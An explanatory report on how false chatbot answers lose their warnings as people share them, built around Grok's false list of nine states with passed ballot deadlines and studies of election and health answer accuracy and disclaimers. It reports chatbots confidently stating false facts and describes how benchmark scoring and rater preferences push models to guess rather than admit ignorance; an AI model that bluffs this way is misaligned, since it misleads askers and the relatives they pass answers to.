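# How false chatbot answers spread through families and private messages

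## What a fabrication is and how it leaves the chat

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok answer questions in fluent prose, and some of those answers are false. The companies that run them acknowledge this, typically in a short line near the answer that tells users to check it. The person who asked the question can read that line, but people also paste answers into messages, send screenshots, or tell a parent over the phone what the chatbot said, and the recipient can get the claim without the warning.

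Few researchers have followed AI answers after people share them, so much of the evidence on what happens next comes from studies of other material, such as rumours, news links and forwarded messages. One false answer did leave a public trail during the 2024 American presidential campaign.

### Grok and the nine ballots

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, the chatbot on X (formerly Twitter). In the summer of 2024, only X's premium subscribers could use it.

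On 21 July 2024 President Joe Biden ended his campaign for re-election. Users asked Grok whether a new candidate still had time to get on the ballot, and Grok answered that the deadline had already passed in nine states: Alabama, Indiana, Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Texas and Washington. The answer was wrong for all nine. Jindal and Sherman (2024) checked each state in *Post says there are 9 states where Biden's name can't be removed*, a fact check for PolitiFact, and found deadlines running from 20 August in Washington, still a month away, to 10 September in Indiana. Biden's name also did not need to be removed, because he was only the presumptive nominee and no state had yet put him on its November ballot. A second version of the answer, which appears in The Washington Post's *Secretaries of state urge Musk to fix AI chatbot* (2024), told users that the ballots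 were "locked and loaded" and that "there's always 2028".

Five secretaries of state, the officials who run elections in their states, wrote to Musk about the false list in an open letter that the Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024) issued on 5 August. They acknowledged that Grok "includes a disclaimer asking users to verify information", but complained that people had captured the list and repeatedly shared it with readers who had never opened Grok.

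One of those shares survives in full. Payne (2024), in *Fact Check*, an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, transcribed an Instagram post from 21 July, the day of Biden's announcement. The post has Grok's name and handle, its opening sentence and the numbered list. It has no disclaimer. Above the list the poster had written, in capitals, that these were states where nobody could remove Biden's name or add another, and that this put more than 130 electoral votes "in the toilet". So the claim had grown on its way from X to Instagram. Grok's text was about a deadline; the caption turned it into a lost election. (The nine states do have 138 electoral votes between them, which makes the sum about the only accurate thing in the post.)

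The poster also credited Grok, so anyone who read the Instagram post could see that a chatbot had written the list, but the post left out the request to verify it.

It is harder to say how far the list travelled. According to the Taipei Times (2024), screenshots of the claim drew millions of views on X, and people began asking the Minnesota secretary of state's office whether it was true. The secretaries wrote of "millions of people" across several platforms. Neither figure is backed by a published count, one person can account for several views, and many people who saw the list may have doubted it. Still, people could see the list on Instagram without a Grok subscription.

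Grok's false answer took ten days to correct. Engadget's *X's Grok chatbot now directs election queries to Vote.gov* reports that when staff of Steve Simon, Minnesota's secretary of state, tried to contact X, they got the reply "Busy now, please check back later". Simon called the company's response a shoulder shrug. Grok kept giving the false answer until 31 July. Simon then approached his counterparts in the other eight states, and those of Michigan, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington signed the letter. They pointed out that ChatGPT already sent people with election questions to CanIVote.org, a site run by the secretaries' national association, and asked X to make Grok do the same.

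X made a change that month, though it chose a different site. Fernando (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot*, that Grok now directed users to Vote.gov for accurate information before answering election questions. The secretaries welcomed the change. It was a sensible fix for the next person who asked Grok about an election, but it did nothing for anyone who already had the July screenshot on their phone, because X had put the new warning inside the chat, where the old disclaimer had been.

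Fact-checkers reached the recipients sooner. PolitiFact received the Instagram post through a system that Meta, Instagram's owner, runs for flagging suspect posts. It published its verdict on 23 July, eight days before Grok stopped repeating the error. This was possible because the post was public. If the same list had gone round a family group chat instead, no outsider would have seen it and the case would have gone undocumented. Every well-documented case of this kind is well documented because it happened in public, so these cases are a biased sample.

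As Simon said, the stakes were low this time because a wrong belief about candidate deadlines doesn't stop anyone from voting. He worried that the next error might be about where or when to vote. Later tests differ on how likely such an error is. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports no factual errors in answers to a fixed set of voter questions in early 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a broader test in which nearly 36% of answers about elections had at least one factual error. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) still found chatbots getting voting facts wrong on the eve of the November midterms.

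### Fabrication, disinformation and deepfakes

Grok's list was a fabrication, meaning a false statement that a model presents as fact without being asked to deceive. Many researchers call this a hallucination. A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on the question and its training, and this process can produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one. Many chatbots also look things up as they answer, which helps when the material they find is good. Grok drew on popular X posts, and Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a non-profit that warns about the dangers of AI, told the reporter of an article carried by the Taipei Times that this could hurt its accuracy. The nine-state list may have started in such posts, but it would still be a fabrication because Grok presented false information as fact to people who wanted a true answer.

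Disinformation is a false claim spread by someone who knows it is false and wants to deceive. Because this depends on what the sender knows and wants, the same sentence can become disinformation, or stop being it, as people pass it on. Someone who believed Grok's list and posted it was spreading a mistake, while someone who posted the list despite having read the fact check was spreading disinformation.

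An awkward case in between is when somebody plants falsehoods online in the hope that chatbots will pick them up. In DW's *Fact check* (2025), Tommaso Canetta, who coordinates fact-checking at the European Digital Media Observatory, described Russian propaganda as pollution in the models' diet. More recent evidence about propaganda is fairly reassuring. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard put false stories from foreign states to popular chatbots, which mostly pushed back. The AI summaries above search results did so less often, but still more often than not. This offers little reassurance about fabrications, because journalists have often debunked a propaganda story before anyone asks a chatbot about it. They can't do that for a mistake a chatbot has not yet made, such as a wrong filing deadline.

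A deepfake is an image, recording or video made with AI to show a person doing or saying something they never did. Shortly before the secretaries wrote their letter, Musk shared a video in which an AI-generated voice of Kamala Harris called Biden "senile", and he did not label it as parody, according to The Decoder's *X's Grok now sends users to vote.gov* (2024). The video's maker chose those words. A viewer mainly needs to know whether Harris really said them, and a "made with AI" label is enough to answer that. The same label on the ballot list would not help readers judge whether the list was correct. The Instagram post in effect had such a label, since it named Grok, but this did not help its readers learn the deadline in Ohio. Much of the public debate on marking AI content is about deepfakes, and the remedies it proposes apply only partly to false text.

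### Where a warning can sit

A caveat here means any signal that a claim may be wrong. It can appear in four places in a chatbot's answer.

| Place | What it looks like | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Interface notice | A line that the app shows around the answer, asking users to verify it | The asker. A recipient sees it only if a screenshot happens to include it |
| In-text hedge | Words of doubt in the answer's own sentences | The asker, and any recipient whose sender keeps those words |
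| Cited source | A link, or the name of an office or publication | The asker, who has to follow it up. A recipient may get the name, and gets a working link only if the sender copies it |
| File label | Provenance metadata, meaning data in a file that records where it came from, or a watermark, a pattern in the output that software can recognise | Mostly software. People see it if their app displays it and the file still has it |

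The interface notice is the cheapest of these for a company and the least informative, because the same line appears beside true and false answers. It leaves the checking to the person who asked. If that person does not check, people who receive the answer later are not told that it needed checking.

A hedge within the answer is more likely to be passed on, because people copy it with the rest of the text. But the chatbot has to include one. DW cites an early 2025 test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, in which ChatGPT misidentified the source of 134 out of 200 news excerpts and signalled doubt in only 15 of its answers. Models have changed a good deal since then, but the Grok list contained no hedge.

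A cited source is a caveat only in the weak sense that it gives a doubtful reader somewhere to check. States United treated this as the most important thing a chatbot can do for a voter. It found that ChatGPT mentioned a state election website in 39% of its answers in early 2026, in the same round of tests in which it made no factual errors. Google's AI summaries named one in 56% of cases until early February, when Google began to replace the summaries on election questions with lists of links. The average number of links rose from under four to nearly ten, but the share of answers that recommended an official site in words fell to zero. The result is mixed for the person who asked and probably worse for anyone they pass the answer to, because "the county clerk's website says so" is easier to repeat than a list of ten links.

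File labels suit images, audio and video. Text copied out of a chat has no file to carry metadata, and a screenshot is a new file with its own metadata. A label also doesn't help if the person or chatbot reading it draws no conclusion from it. DW reports that in May 2025 Grok told X users that a video of an impossibly large anaconda was real, even though it had recognised a ChatGPT watermark in the footage.

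### Who asks, and who only receives

The asker is the person who asked the chatbot the question and saw its answer. A recipient is anyone who gets the claim from another person and never saw the original chat. A pass is any transfer of the claim from one person to another, whether by copying, forwarding, screenshot or retelling.

Some people who read a chatbot's answer are neither clearly askers nor clearly recipients. xAI opened Grok to all X users in December 2024, and by March 2025 people could tag it in a public post and have it reply there, as Heise's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* describes. Over the next six months, users tagged Grok in 447,083 posts to request a fact check of somebody else's post, according to a working paper covered by the online publication Indicator. Strangers can read those replies without having asked anything, but unlike recipients, they see the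 reply where Grok posted it, with the question above it.

Askers and non-askers differ most visibly in age. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 66% of those under 30 ever use chatbots, compared with 61% of those aged 30 to 49, 42% of those aged 50 to 64, and 23% of those aged 65 and over. Daily use falls more steeply, from about a third of adults under 50 to 7% of the oldest group. Older people are also less likely to know what chatbots are. Only one in five of the oldest group had heard a lot about them, and roughly three in ten had heard nothing or gave no answer. This last figure may matter as much as the usage numbers, because someone who has never heard of chatbots can't read "ChatGPT says" and supply the missing disclaimer from experience, as a younger recipient can.

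Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans 50 and older don't use chatbots* (2026) reports that 77% of over-65s never use chatbots, but some of them still read AI answers directly. In the same survey, 38% of the over-65s said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Even if every chatbot user in that age group were among them, 15% of older Americans would be reading AI summaries without using a chatbot. A further 14% were not sure whether they read them, which suggests that some people see AI text without recognising it. People who read a summary above their own search results are much more like people who ask a chatbot than people who are sent its answers, since they typed the query and have the page in front of them. At most 77% of over-65s, then, know chatbots only through other people. Pew's published results do not cover whether anyone had received a chatbot's answer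 from a friend or relative, and how many older people do is unknown. The maximum has fallen since 2024, when only 12% of the over-65s had used a chatbot, though Pew worded the question slightly differently that year.

People also ask chatbots questions on someone else's behalf. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, from January 2026. Software removed identifying details, a language model summarised each conversation, and a classifier sorted the conversations by purpose and by whom they concerned. Roughly one in seven questions about symptoms and existing conditions concerned someone other than the user, such as a child, an ageing parent or a partner.

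People may well mistake that figure for a measure of how often AI health advice reaches relatives. It covers only symptom and condition questions, which made up nearly one in five of the health conversations, so questions identifiably about another person's illness come to a little under 3% of health conversations. The true share is probably higher, because the classifier filed ambiguous questions under general information. Many of these other people are also too young to be sent the answer. Infant and child health alone accounted for 6.8% of symptom questions, which could be close to half of those asked for somebody else.

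More basically, the researchers could see what people asked but not what they did next. A son who asks about his mother's dizziness might forward the answer to her, ring her doctor, or decide it is nothing and keep quiet. She might be sitting beside him, reading the screen. The one-in-seven figure can also miss forwarded answers, because the study counts a general question about food safety or supplements as being about nobody in particular, and people send answers like that to family groups. The share of answers forwarded could therefore be higher or lower than one in seven. The figure shows only that thousands of people in a single month's sample, on one product, asked a chatbot questions because they were looking after somebody. The sample was also global, with only about 22% of conversations from the United States, so it does not match Pew's age groups neatly.

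Together, the two studies make it plausible that many AI claims pass from younger people who use chatbots to older relatives who do not, though neither study measured this.

### From model to next pass

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her father can take a common painkiller with his blood-pressure tablets, and it wrongly says he can. Depending on the model, the answer may express some doubt, and the company that runs the app may show a notice beside it. The woman, or asker, can see all of this but may not take it in.

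Then she passes the answer on to her father. She can copy all of it, copy only the sentence that seems to matter, take a screenshot, or call him and put it in her own words. Her choice determines which caveats reach him. He has to judge the claim by its wording and the fact that it came from his daughter, and he may not know that a chatbot was involved.

If he believes it, he may pass it on, perhaps to a brother who takes the same tablets, or to a group of old colleagues on WhatsApp or another closed messaging app, where only chosen recipients can see the messages. If a careful reader in that group asked where he got it, he would truthfully say that it came from his daughter.

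## How often chatbots are wrong, and what warnings they give

### Why models guess

When a chatbot has no reliable information about a painkiller and a blood-pressure tablet, it can abstain, which means declining to answer or replying "I don't know", but it often guesses instead. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's own birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. Over three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

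Kalai, who works at OpenAI, and his co-authors trace such guesses to both stages of a model's training. In the first stage, the model learns from a huge body of text which sequences of words are likely. This works well for spelling, which follows patterns. But a person's name doesn't predict their birthday, so the date has to appear in the text for the model to learn it, and a single mention may not be enough.

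The paper puts a floor under the resulting errors by comparing writing with an easier task, sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half random errors, and count a statement as "true" if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then

E ≥ 2S − R/W − δ

E is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and S is the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly. R and W are the numbers of possible right and wrong answers. δ measures how far off the model's probabilities are, and is usually small after the first stage. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so R/W is less than 1%. If the model sorts birthdays no better than a coin toss, S is one half, and nearly every birthday it writes will be wrong. A related result is that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

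These minimum error rates apply even if the training text contains no mistakes. But they describe a model that has only been through the first stage of training. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would never be wrong, so the second stage, in which companies refine the model's behaviour, could teach it to abstain. Kalai and colleagues think it often fails to do so because of how benchmarks are scored. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Since wrong answers lose no points, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising abstention.

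*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a second pressure. People who rate answers during a model's training often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, so the model learns to sound sure.

Guesses made this way also tend to be specific. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a bluffer who writes "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn". The precise answer looks more like knowledge and is easier to repeat to someone else.

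### Error rates on voting questions

Chatbot error rates vary from test to test. Four recent tests using American election questions found failure rates ranging from zero to more than a third of answers. The highest and lowest figures, from Bloomberg Government and States United, were discussed earlier in connection with Grok. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) put 2,400 prompts to six models in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. Gardner (2026) reports on a larger project by her non-profit, Innovating for the Public Good, in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. McQue's article on the eve of the midterms took its figures from that project.

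| Test | What the testers asked, and when | What counted as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United | ChatGPT and Google's AI search results; 402 responses, mostly about three states; January and February 2026 | A factual claim that official sources contradict | 0% |
| Gardner | Seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini; questions about how to vote, taken from Google's autocomplete; October 2026 | A stated fact that is wrong or outdated | 13.9% |
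| de la Fuente and colleagues | Six named models; 900 English answers about voting in ten states; June 2026 | An answer that is wrong, outdated, or missing something the voter needs | 29% |
| Bloomberg Government | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok; the election questions in a set of more than 3,100 about the news; published May 2026 | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |

Much of the variation in error rates comes from what the testers counted as errors. When States United asked ChatGPT who was running for governor, 88.9% of its answers left out declared candidates, but the testers counted none of these as errors. Google's switch to lists of links probably also lowered its error rate, because at least 79 of the 402 responses were links under a nine-word introduction, which leaves little room for a factual mistake. Accuracy did still improve, since States United had found errors in 8.2%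 of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's a few months earlier.

De la Fuente and colleagues, by contrast, counted omissions as failures. In 16% of the English answers, the core fact was right, but the answer left out something that could have led a voter to miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. Without those answers, their failure rate falls to 12%, close to Gardner's 13.9% on much the same definition. The two teams asked different questions four months apart, so their agreement gives these figures some support. Chatbots in 2026 seem to have gotten about one in eight practical voting questions wrong. Fewer of those mistakes would have stopped anyone from voting. Gardner estimates that 5.9% of answers could make someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

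The figure has limitations. De la Fuente and colleagues chose their ten states partly because the rules there had recently changed or were in dispute, which probably increased the errors. They asked each question once, although a model can answer the same question differently each time. They reached five of the six models through interfaces for software developers, which may lack the election safeguards of the ordinary apps.

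Accuracy also varies widely between chatbots, which an average doesn't show. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark all fell between 61% and 66%. Muse Spark twice gave the date of the election as 4 November 2026, a day late. DeepSeek's model drew on past elections in a fifth of its answers. These were the default free versions, which most casual users see. In Gardner's October sample, Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. She concludes that the choice of chatbot matters more than the choice of question. A recipient who hears only that "AI says so" doesn't know which chatbot gave the answer, which would help in judging its reliability.

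Links don't help much in telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones. De la Fuente and colleagues found no clear relation between how a model cited sources and how accurate it was. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were similarly accurate, though they gave very different numbers and kinds of links.

Chatbots also gave less accurate answers in Spanish than in English. The share of accurate and complete answers was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish, while the share that were wrong or outdated was 12% in English and 18% in Spanish. Gardner found that 32% of Spanish voting questions produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A refusal gives the asker nothing false to pass on, but it is little help to someone facing a voter registration deadline.

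The same six models did far better when the question contained a false claim. De la Fuente and colleagues wrote 50 leading questions about familiar controversies, such as voting by non-citizens and tampering with voter rolls. All six refuted the claims at high rates, and none endorsed them more than 4% of the time. This fits NPR's experience with foreign propaganda, which journalists had often already debunked.

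But earlier debunking does not always help. In the summer, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims then circulating online, on subjects from wars to royal quarrels. Multiple models repeated misinformation, sometimes after Full Fact had published articles on the claims.

None of these tests compares chatbots with what people would otherwise have used. The UK's AI Security Institute notes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that people who looked up political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who used a search engine. That is a good reason not to take "one in eight" to mean that one in eight people were misled. The finding is less reassuring about any particular false answer, because the person who receives it can forward it as easily as a true one.

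### Error rates on health questions

An older test of health answers had more alarming results. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a BMJ Open study in which researchers put 250 prompts to Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok in February 2025. They called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment, or to harm, without professional guidance. By this standard, 30% of answers were somewhat problematic and another 20% were highly problematic.

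The researchers wrote the prompts to push chatbots towards bad advice, and they accept that this may have overstated the problem. The 50% failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how often chatbots give bad answers to ordinary questions, such as one about blood-pressure tablets. Open-ended prompts, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, where their training data presumably included plenty of authoritative text, and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition.

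The chatbots also refused only two of the 250 prompts. Both refusals came from Meta AI, on anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments. The other answers were confident, with few caveats, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list of references. This is what one would expect from models that had learned to guess, though the study did not examine how they were trained.

The companies have replaced their models several times since February 2025, and newer ones may well do better on the same prompts. BMJ Group identifies the chatbots by product, not by version. The November 2026 audit described below includes models from 2026, but it does not show whether they are more accurate, because its designers chose not to mark answers right or wrong. It measures how often the answers carry a warning.

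### Disclaimers and referrals

AI models used to include more warnings in their medical answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They looked for disclaimers, meaning explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional and that its answer should not replace professional advice. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model in the study, included a disclaimer in 26.3% of its answers. The average fell to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers.

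A trend that starts from a single model deserves some suspicion, and the yearly averages cover wide differences: Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers in a year when the average was 7.5%. Still, all four of the 2025 models were at or below 2.1%, so the direction is hard to doubt. (The paper reports a similar fall for questions about medical images, to 1.05%, but that average is impossible to square with its own figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave a disclaimer on 69% of chest X-rays.)

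How often a chatbot gave a disclaimer depended as much on the subject of the question as on the year. GPT-3.5 Turbo attached one to 80.7% of its mental-health answers but to only 0.3% of its answers about medication safety and drug interactions. So even in 2022, a woman who asked it about her father's painkiller would almost never have seen a disclaimer.

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models on 19 mental-health cases, from depression to ordinary grief. Each case had three versions, in the voices of a clinician, a caregiver and a patient, and each version had five questions. Every model answered each prompt three times, for a total of 35,055 answers. Of these, 85% advised the user to consult a professional, and 11% included a disclaimer that the model was an AI, was not a doctor, or was not qualified to advise.

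Both studies can be right, because a referral ("Ask your pharmacist") is a different caveat from a disclaimer ("I am an AI, not a doctor"). A referral gives people a next step, but it doesn't tell them that they are talking to an AI or why its answer may be unreliable. Sharma and colleagues explicitly did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so the 2025 models could have given every user that advice and still scored 0.97%.

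The increase from 0.97% to 11% probably doesn't mean that disclaimers are recovering. GPT-3.5 Turbo appears in both studies. Sharma and colleagues found disclaimers in 80.7% of its mental-health answers, while the later audit found rates of 24% for caregivers, 12% for patients and 4% for clinicians. Since the model's name is the same, most of the difference must come from the questions, the method of counting, or changes that OpenAI made in between. A few models also account for much of the 11%. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus included disclaimers in 91% of its answers, while 21 of the 41 models did so in fewer than 2%.

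The caregiver prompts are the closest to the family cases in this report. In one, a man writes that his wife has been "really down" for four months and asks what the model would recommend. On these prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash gave almost no disclaimers, while Claude Fable 5 gave them in 1% of answers and Grok 4.6 in 39%. All four models referred the caregiver to a professional at least 95% of the time.

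The 11% figure is the more reliable of the two totals. Flathers and colleagues used a language model to do the counting and checked it against human coders on a sample of 200 answers. The coders agreed fairly well with each other about disclaimers but poorly about what counted as a referral. They found referrals in 74% of the sample, while the model found them in 85%.

When a chatbot's answer is passed on, a referral such as "ask your doctor" has an advantage over a disclaimer because it makes sense even to someone who doesn't know a chatbot was involved. But referrals appear in 95% of answers to caregivers and patients, so they do little to help these readers tell a good answer from a bad one, and the interface notice has the same problem.

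Cautions about a particular treatment are more informative, and they were common. The audit found 541 answers that mentioned a benzodiazepine, a sedative that can cause dependence, for generalised anxiety. All but two warned about dependence, set a time limit or said the drug was not a first choice, and the two exceptions came from older models. Most newer models no longer include the statement about themselves but still give cautions about the medicine.

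Both teams used developer interfaces, so they counted only disclaimers in the answer's text, not notices in the app's interface. The disclaimers that have largely disappeared are therefore ones that an asker could have copied along with the answer. The app still shows a notice, but it isn't copied with the answer.

### Whether askers heed a warning

People who ask chatbots questions can also ignore a warning they have seen. For *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar ran an online experiment with 477 people who believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant picked one prompt from a list, received a false answer, and rated its credibility. The assistant told people, for example, that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer, according to McVerry's (2026) article for Penn State University, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification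 tools help, researchers find*.

The researchers varied two things, the assistant's manner and the help it offered with checking. Some participants got a highly conversational assistant and others a less conversational one. Within each of these groups, participants had one of four set-ups:

- no warning and no means of checking
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a button that they could press to check whether evidence backed the answer
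- the same kind of button, which they had to press before going on

This makes eight groups of about 60 people each. The researchers registered the design in advance, which limits their freedom to pick an analysis afterwards that makes the results look better.

People found the false answers more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar explain this by saying that a chatty style suppresses the common prejudice that machines are mechanical and incapable of judgement. In an earlier conference abstract on the same 477 people, they attributed the effect to a feeling of social presence instead. The effect is the same in both accounts, but the reason for it looks less settled.

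When checking was optional, nearly half of the participants did it, and people who checked trusted the answer less. Some of them presumably pressed the button because they already doubted the answer, so the check can't explain all of their lower trust. The compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone had to press it, although it would be tiresome in everyday use. Neither McVerry nor the abstracts give the size of any effect, so it is impossible to judge whether a button can undo the harm done by a friendly manner.

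Nearly half of the participants who had a choice checked a piece of false health advice, but the share is probably lower outside the laboratory. The participants knew that they were testing something, had only one answer to think about, and needed one click to reach a checking page that the researchers had already built. Someone at home has to open another site and work out what to search for.

The icon alone did not reduce trust, though with groups of this size the experiment could have missed a small effect. Of the four set-ups, the icon is the closest to the warning line that real chatbots show near their answers. If it does so little for askers, who can see it, companies have a weak case for treating it as a safeguard for anyone else.

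## How warnings are lost in copying, retelling and AI rewriting

A warning that the asker ignored could still help the next person, if it reached them.

### Copied text, screenshots and links

Copying a chatbot's answer keeps any caveats in the text but drops the warning shown in the interface. Source links don't always survive. In *Sources urls don't show up when copying the answer from ChatGPT*, a complaint on OpenAI's user forum, Munzer described pressing the copy button under an answer and getting a numbered placeholder instead of each web address, although the links worked on the website. Another user reported the same problem. People who received such a copy saw what looked like footnotes but had no links to the sources. The complaint dates from the time of GPT-4o, so OpenAI may well have fixed the fault since.

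A screenshot can include the notice and the chatbot's name, unless the asker crops them out. But a long answer does not fit on a phone screen, so the screenshot may leave out a hedge in the last paragraph. The recipient also cannot click on links in an image.

The companies would rather people sent a link. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ* once described links as replacing "the old and burdensome method of sharing screenshots". A share link opens a page on the company's site that shows all or part of the chat, so the recipient can see that a chatbot wrote the answer and can read it with all its hedges. The recipient can also easily tell the sender's additions from the chatbot's text, which readers of the Instagram post about the nine ballots could not easily do.

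What else the recipient gets depends on the product. The table below draws on OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats*, Mistral AI's *How do I share a conversation from Le Chat*, and Google's help pages on Gemini and Search's AI Mode, which answers queries in a chat.

| Product | What the link shows | Messages the asker sends later | Can the sender withdraw the link? | Can the recipient continue the chat? |
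|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal account | The whole chat or one response | Only if the sender updates the link | Yes | Yes, in a private copy |
| Claude, public link | The chat, without attached files | Only if the sender updates the link | Yes | No |
| Gemini | The whole chat, or one prompt and response | No | Yes, and it expires after six months by default | Usually, if the recipient is an adult |
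| Google AI Mode | The whole thread so far | No | Yes | Yes |
| Le Chat | A cloned snapshot | No | No | Yes, separately from the original |

The third column matters most for a false answer. Suppose the woman who asked about her father's painkiller sends him a link, then asks the chatbot whether it is sure. It apologises and says that he should not combine the two drugs after all. The page her father sees still shows the first answer. With ChatGPT or Claude she can update the link, and with Gemini she can delete it and send a new one, but in either case she has to remember to do it. If she had sent a screenshot, she could not change or recall it, and Anthropic warns users that turning off a link does not remove copies that other people have made.

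Gemini users can share just one prompt with its answer, and ChatGPT users can limit a link to one response. The recipient has less to read, but the answer often depends on earlier messages that they cannot see. If the woman had told the chatbot earlier in the chat that her father's kidneys were healthy, the brother who takes the same tablets would not learn that the answer assumed this.

Someone who receives a shared chat and continues it is now using the app themselves and can see its warning. Google takes this furthest, because shared links to the AI summaries at the top of its search results open in AI Mode, where the recipient can ask follow-up questions.

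OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not mention in these help pages whether the shared page shows the notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. Even if it does, the recipient has to open the link to see it. People rarely send a parent a link without adding a line such as "it says you can take both", and the parent may well read only that line.

### What a retelling keeps

The woman might also ring her father, and she would then have to rebuild the answer from memory. The best evidence on what she would leave out comes from three economists. The latest version of their working paper, *The transmission of reliable and unreliable information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, February 2026), reports that when people pass on a claim by word of mouth, they lose more than twice as much of the information about its reliability as of the claim itself. The detailed figures that follow come from an August 2025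 version under the same title (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025), which put the ratio at about three to one. The newer wording may simply be more cautious, since the ratio was close to three in the main experiment but only just above two when the economists paid people on a different basis.

More than 5,000 people took part in the online experiments. In the main one, 540 Americans listened to a recording of two short forecasts, about house prices in a city and revenue at a retailer. The researchers hid the names (New York and Walmart) so that participants couldn't look anything up or rely on what they already believed. Each forecast predicted either a rise or a fall, and each had a reliable and an unreliable version. For some participants, the versions differed only in words such as "definitely" and "possibly" and in a statement of the speaker's confidence. For others, the unreliable speaker also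 stumbled, cited poor evidence and admitted to having no relevant credentials.

Participants then recorded a voice message for each forecast, passing on what they had heard. One in ten had a chance of winning $20, and that chance rose the more closely their message's effect on other people's beliefs matched the original's. They therefore had a financial reason to retell the forecast faithfully, which most people forwarding an answer to their relatives do not have.

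Another 1,510 people heard either an original forecast or someone's retelling of it. They estimated what would happen to house prices or revenue, what the original speaker had predicted, and how likely that prediction was to be roughly right. The researchers again paid for accuracy to discourage careless answers.

To measure what a retelling destroys, Graeber and colleagues compared how strongly the two groups of listeners reacted to differences between the originals:

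loss = (shift among listeners to originals − shift among listeners to retellings) / shift among listeners to originals

Retelling weakened the claim itself. Among people who heard the original forecasts, changing the prediction from a fall to a rise shifted their idea of what the speaker had predicted by 1.37 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers normally vary. Among people who heard retellings, the same change in the original shifted it by only 0.88. That is a loss of about 36%, although the paper gives it as about 34%.

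For reliability, the shift fell from 1.18 standard deviations to 0.12, a loss of about 90% (the researchers report about 91%). Someone who heard a retelling had a fair idea of what the forecaster had said but almost no idea whether the forecaster was reliable.

Transcripts of the messages show how this happened. Depending on the coder, 87% to 95% of retellings included the prediction, while 30% to 45% included anything about its reliability. The retellings averaged 114 words, about half the length of the originals, but brevity was not the main problem. Even among messages of 200 to 300 words, which were longer than the originals, only a fifth clearly mentioned reliability. People used the extra words to discuss building permits and household budgets. Retellings with at least one cue about reliability still dropped many others, which accounted for at least half of the gap between the two kinds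 of loss.

A natural guess is that retelling makes a shaky claim more persuasive by stripping off its warnings. On average it did not. Listeners to the originals changed their own forecasts about twice as much after a reliable message as after an unreliable one. Listeners to retellings changed them by about the same amount after either. But the reliable messages had come down, losing about half of their influence, while the unreliable ones stayed roughly where they were. A retold shaky claim had lost its warnings and also some of its clarity, and the two losses more or less cancelled out. (Where the person retelling it had left out reliability altogether, listeners did overreact to unreliable forecasts.)

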